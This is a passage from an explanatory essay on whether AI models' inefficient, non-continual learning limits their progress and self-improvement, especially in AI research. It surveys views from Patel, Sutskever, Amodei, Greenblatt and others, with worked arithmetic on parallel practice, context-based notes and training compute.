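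Patel applies the same reasoning to AI research. Some of his opponents expect today's clumsy training to produce an automated researcher, whose many copies will discover an efficient way to learn. Patel compares this to the joke "We're losing money on every sale, but we'll make it up in volume." People have looked for such a method for most of a century, and he finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn would discover one.

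Ilya Sutskever thinks the deeper weakness is how little models get out of their training. In Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever says models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares them to an imagined student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and says models are an even more extreme case. He thinks a second student, who does well after 100 hours, will probably have the better career.

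Evolution might explain why people see and move so well, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to explain people's ability in them. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning than current AI systems do. He also mentions Yann LeCun's point that people learn to drive in about ten hours, but adds that they have had good vision since early childhood. LeCun's broader objection, described in the section on video, is that text is too narrow to teach a system how the world works, which would make language models a poor path to human-level intelligence. This objection matters less for AI research than for robotics, because AI researchers work mostly with code, text and numbers.

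Sutskever also points out that in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it produces an answer, and it learns nothing until something grades that answer. A chess player who loses a piece knows immediately that something went wrong. If a model could detect a failed line of research as quickly, it could learn from the decision that led to it without finishing the project. The network that estimated how many steps a robot still needed to fold a shirt gave similar feedback before the task was finished.

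Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed doubt that training in advance can ever be enough. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever a model has learned is only an approximation and needs constant updating. This applies to AI laboratories too. A laboratory keeps changing its code, chips and models, so a model trained on its methods in spring may be out of date by autumn.

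None of these critics thinks the problem is permanent. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", and he and Javed have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. Sutskever takes human learning as proof that it can be done. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. He expects enormous consequences when that happens, because copies of the AI could pool what they had learned from every job in the economy.

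### Why it might not

Dario Amodei accepts that models need far more data than people but guesses that this probably doesn't matter. In Patel's interview with him, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he places pre-training somewhere between human evolution and human learning. A language model starts from random numbers, without the structure that evolution gives a brain. On this view, a model can need trillions of words in pre-training and still adapt quickly to whatever is in its context afterwards.

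Amodei also disagrees with Patel about the purpose of practice environments. He says Anthropic builds them to get models to generalise, not to teach every skill. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and performed poorly on other text. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web, and models began to do things nobody had specifically trained them to do, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices by roughly working out how the two were related. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to have the same effect once the tasks are varied enough.

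The evidence from 2026 partly supports both Amodei and Sutskever. In the text games described earlier, Claude Opus 5 learned almost as fast when the details changed, but Claude Sonnet 5 did not. Robots usually succeeded at unfamiliar tasks, but less often than at many familiar ones. Models generalise, but on work that differs a lot from their training, they don't do so as reliably as Amodei's argument requires.

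Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Patel's June essay that human and machine learning differ in degree. In his view, people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. A model could do this through reinforcement learning, but it is worse than people at judging its own work and learns less from each case. Greenblatt thought both weaknesses were shrinking. He also thought slow learning was usually not the main limit, because models in mid-2025 couldn't match a programmer who had three hours for a task, which is little time for learning on the job to make a difference. He guessed that AI would fully automate AI research before it learned from experience as efficiently as the best people do.

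Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was also less sceptical than Patel on many points. Transformer quotes his view that models without continual learning would still have a "transformational impact". Such models could transform the economy even if they never improved themselves.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, argues that methods that let a model learn by changing its weights may already exist and only need scaling up. An overhang is unused potential that could suddenly become capability. The essay's main examples are two Google designs, Titans and Hope. Titans has an extra memory network that changes its own weights when it processes surprising text. In Hope, different parts of the model change at different speeds. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion, though the researchers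 also added part of the Hope design to an existing model with eight billion. If such methods worked in a leading model, an agent could remember weeks of work without condensing it into a summary.

Scaling up may not be enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Hope probably just makes a model "forget a little bit less". It still relies on people to supply tidy training data, whereas a worker has to collect the evidence and identify the problem. Ali Behrouz, who led the research on Hope, also doubted that it was enough. A commenter on the overhang essay adds that developers lack suitable training text, because books and PDFs don't show someone failing, getting feedback and improving.

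In the November comparison, context helped far more than weight updates. This result also gives little sign that updating the weights has a large hidden advantage, but the study did not test Titans or Hope.

### Notes, long contexts and retraining as substitutes

A developer may be able to get most of the benefit of online learning without ever updating a model in use. *When Memories Get Good* illustrates this with invented numbers. A model has a context of a million tokens and keeps half of it free for the current task. It does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each, so it fills the other half in

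500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

By then the developer has released a better model, which inherits the notes, shortens them and continues. If most notes only record where to find the details, the model might need 1,000 tokens a day, and the space would last 500 days. The essay argues that if the time between releases shrank to a day or an hour, the result would be equivalent to continual learning.

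In this scheme, the notes hold knowledge specific to one workplace, and each new model brings more general ability. The essay attributes the poor quality of today's notes to the difficulty of predicting what a fresh copy of the model won't know and how it will interpret the notes. Developers could train this skill by rewarding notes that help later copies on both similar and unrelated tasks, so that models also learn when to ignore a note.

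A longer context would reduce the need for notes. Patel makes this argument in his later essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* before criticising it. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, so perhaps a developer could fit six months of experience into the context. If the employee reads and thinks the equivalent of 40,000 tokens a day, 125 working days would come to five million tokens. That is only a few times more than the one to two million that Transformer gave for the longest contexts in January 2026. Images and video would use far more tokens.

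Patel doubts that a model trained mostly on short tasks will perform well over such a long record. He also points out that one context can't hold the lessons from millions of users. He estimates that 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computation goes to running models for customers, which currently does almost nothing to improve the models. Putting those lessons into the weights would save space in the context and, he thinks, help the model generalise from them. The weight-update experiments support his view when the lesson is a habit or a faint pattern, but for facts a plain record was usually enough.

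Frequent retraining could close part of this gap. In a comment on Patel's June essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, described a gradual route in which developers fine-tune the model every week, and eventually every day, on data that increasingly comes from real jobs. He called this a "janky" solution that better ones would later replace. Developers would still have to test each new version for lost abilities.

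### The prediction for 2026

Transformer reported a much bolder forecast by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, that in 2026 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way". In the summer of 2025, Amodei had said more cautiously that there was some evidence the problem was less difficult than it seemed.

Continual learning improved in 2026 but was not fully solved. By autumn, the strongest models clearly learned from practice at games, but they learned through their context and notes. Methods that update a model's weights had worked mainly in small models.

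Douglas didn't define "satisfying", and its meaning depends on the job. A programmer might be satisfied with an agent that keeps track of a project for a week. Patel wanted an assistant that knows his channel after six months as well as a human editor would, and none of the tests described earlier lasted that long. Robots learned some narrow jobs quickly, but they remained much less reliable at new tasks.

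Patel forecast in December 2025 that 2026 would bring partial progress and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. The first part fits what happened better than Douglas's prediction, and it is too early to judge the second.

### When copies can practise in parallel

Responding to Patel's joke about volume, a commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* argued that AI copies working together could learn a skill faster than a person even if they needed 1,000 times as much data, because tens of thousands of them could collect it at once. The commenter said this wouldn't work for learning how to win a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

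Suppose a person learns a skill in 50 trials that take a day each, and an AI needs 5,000. The developer runs 1,000 copies and combines what they learn. If the trials don't depend on each other, each copy does five and the group finishes in five days. If every trial depends on the result of the last, only one copy can work at a time and learning takes 5,000 days.

Many skills fall in between, because the learner can try several things at once but needs the results before choosing what to try next. If the 5,000 trials divide equally into *k* successive rounds, the time with 1,000 copies is

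days = k × max(1, 5 / k)

| Successive rounds | Trials in each round | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5 days |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5 days |
| 50 | 100 | 50 days |
| 500 | 10 | 500 days |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 days, or almost 14 years |

The AI beats the person only if it can learn in fewer than 50 rounds. Adding copies helps only up to a point. With 50 rounds, 100 copies are enough and the other 900 are idle.

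When trials can't run in parallel, short trials can still keep the total time low. If each trial takes five minutes instead of a day, 5,000 in a row take about 17 days. Cost can matter more than time. At $1 per trial, the AI's practice costs $5,000, a small expense for a company. At $1 million per trial, it costs $5 billion, compared with $50 million for the person.

The AI also has to learn a shared skill only once. A thousand people would need 50,000 trials between them, ten times the 5,000 the AI needs to teach all its copies. But this advantage disappears if every workplace is different, as in the macrophage example. If each of 1,000 laboratories needed its own 5,000 trials, the AI would need five million, a hundred times as many as the people.

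Patel calls a field "grindable" if a developer can run many attempts in parallel in a simulator that starts from the same point and behaves the same way each time. Programming is grindable because a thousand agents can each get a copy of the same faulty code. Ordering something from Amazon is easy to check but harder to practise, since the company would block a thousand bots going through its checkout. Developers can build imitation websites, but so far this has taken a lot of human work. Nobody can make a realistic copy of an election or a new company's first five years.

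### AI research as a test

Much of AI research suits systems that learn slowly unusually well, because it gives quick, clear feedback. A program either passes its checks or fails, a timer shows whether training code got faster, and benchmarks give a score within minutes or hours. As expected, AI agents have made their clearest gains on research problems with a numerical score.

Researchers get much less feedback on their judgement. It may take a year to find out whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and nobody sees what would have happened had the laboratory chosen another. When Anthropic tested models on choosing next steps, they often improved on a researcher's bad decision but seldom on a good one. Amodei's remaining doubts are about this kind of work. In his interview with Patel, he was very confident about programming and other tasks that can be checked, but less so about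 planning a mission to Mars or making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR. He still expected models to succeed, because he already saw them transferring skills from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them.

Large training runs are slow and expensive, so no developer can try 5,000 of them. Researchers test ideas on small models first. In his interview, Sutskever argued that much can be discovered this way. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the current boom, used two graphics chips. The paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 in any experiment. Patel objected that the transformer became standard only after people had confirmed that it worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. An AI could therefore practise finding promising ideas on small models, but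 it would get far fewer chances to learn which ones still work in a leading model.

Physical science is even slower. Better chips would speed up AI research, but someone has to manufacture and test each new design. More software agents can't make an experiment in a chip factory finish sooner, although better simulations could reduce the number of experiments needed.

Fast progress in programming could still speed up progress in other areas. Kokotajlo argued that AI able to outperform human programmers would speed up research so much that a learning method that might otherwise arrive in 2032 could arrive in 2028. The commenter on Patel's December essay made a similar argument, with an example in which the remaining research takes one to three years instead of 5 to 15. This answers part of Patel's objection, because people could come up with the crucial idea while AI runs many more experiments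 for them.

But the commenter's example requires research to go about five times as fast, and in September 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had not yet caused even a sustained doubling of progress. This doesn't refute Kokotajlo and the commenter, who were describing future systems, but their argument depends on a much larger speed-up than any laboratory has reported.

If someone did find a way for AI to learn as efficiently as people, the effects could be sudden. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime of thinking and learning takes roughly 3 × 10²³ calculations, and in 2025 he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. That is enough for

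10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

After one training run, an AI that learned as much from each calculation as a person does would have far more experience than any person. Greenblatt says efficient learning might need much more computation per example, in which case the change would be slower.

### Preventing, slowing or confining self-improvement

When people call learning a bottleneck, they may mean that slow learning prevents self-improvement, slows it down or confines it to certain fields. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others.

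Slow learning has not prevented self-improvement if the term includes AI helping people build its successor. Whether it prevents AI from building a better successor alone is still an open question. Patel comes closest to claiming that it does when he doubts that automated researchers could discover how to learn like people. Models with fixed weights, good notes and regular retraining would refute that claim if they produced a better successor without human help. Nobody has reported this, but that doesn't show that slow learning is the reason.

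The claim that slow learning slows self-improvement is much easier to defend. People have to spot repeated mistakes, build practice tasks and explain things that a colleague would remember. How much time this takes is unknown, because the laboratories' published figures don't separate poor learning from other weaknesses. Faster learning also wouldn't remove limits such as the supply of computation or safety pauses. For example, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model and set a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement.

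If slow learning only confines self-improvement to certain skills, AI could improve rapidly at programming and running experiments while people continued to choose what to study. The set of skills would change over time. Patel himself expects computer use to improve quickly once AI can build accurate copies of common applications to practise on. Research judgement is harder to simulate because a realistic practice environment would have to contain the answers to questions nobody has investigated yet.
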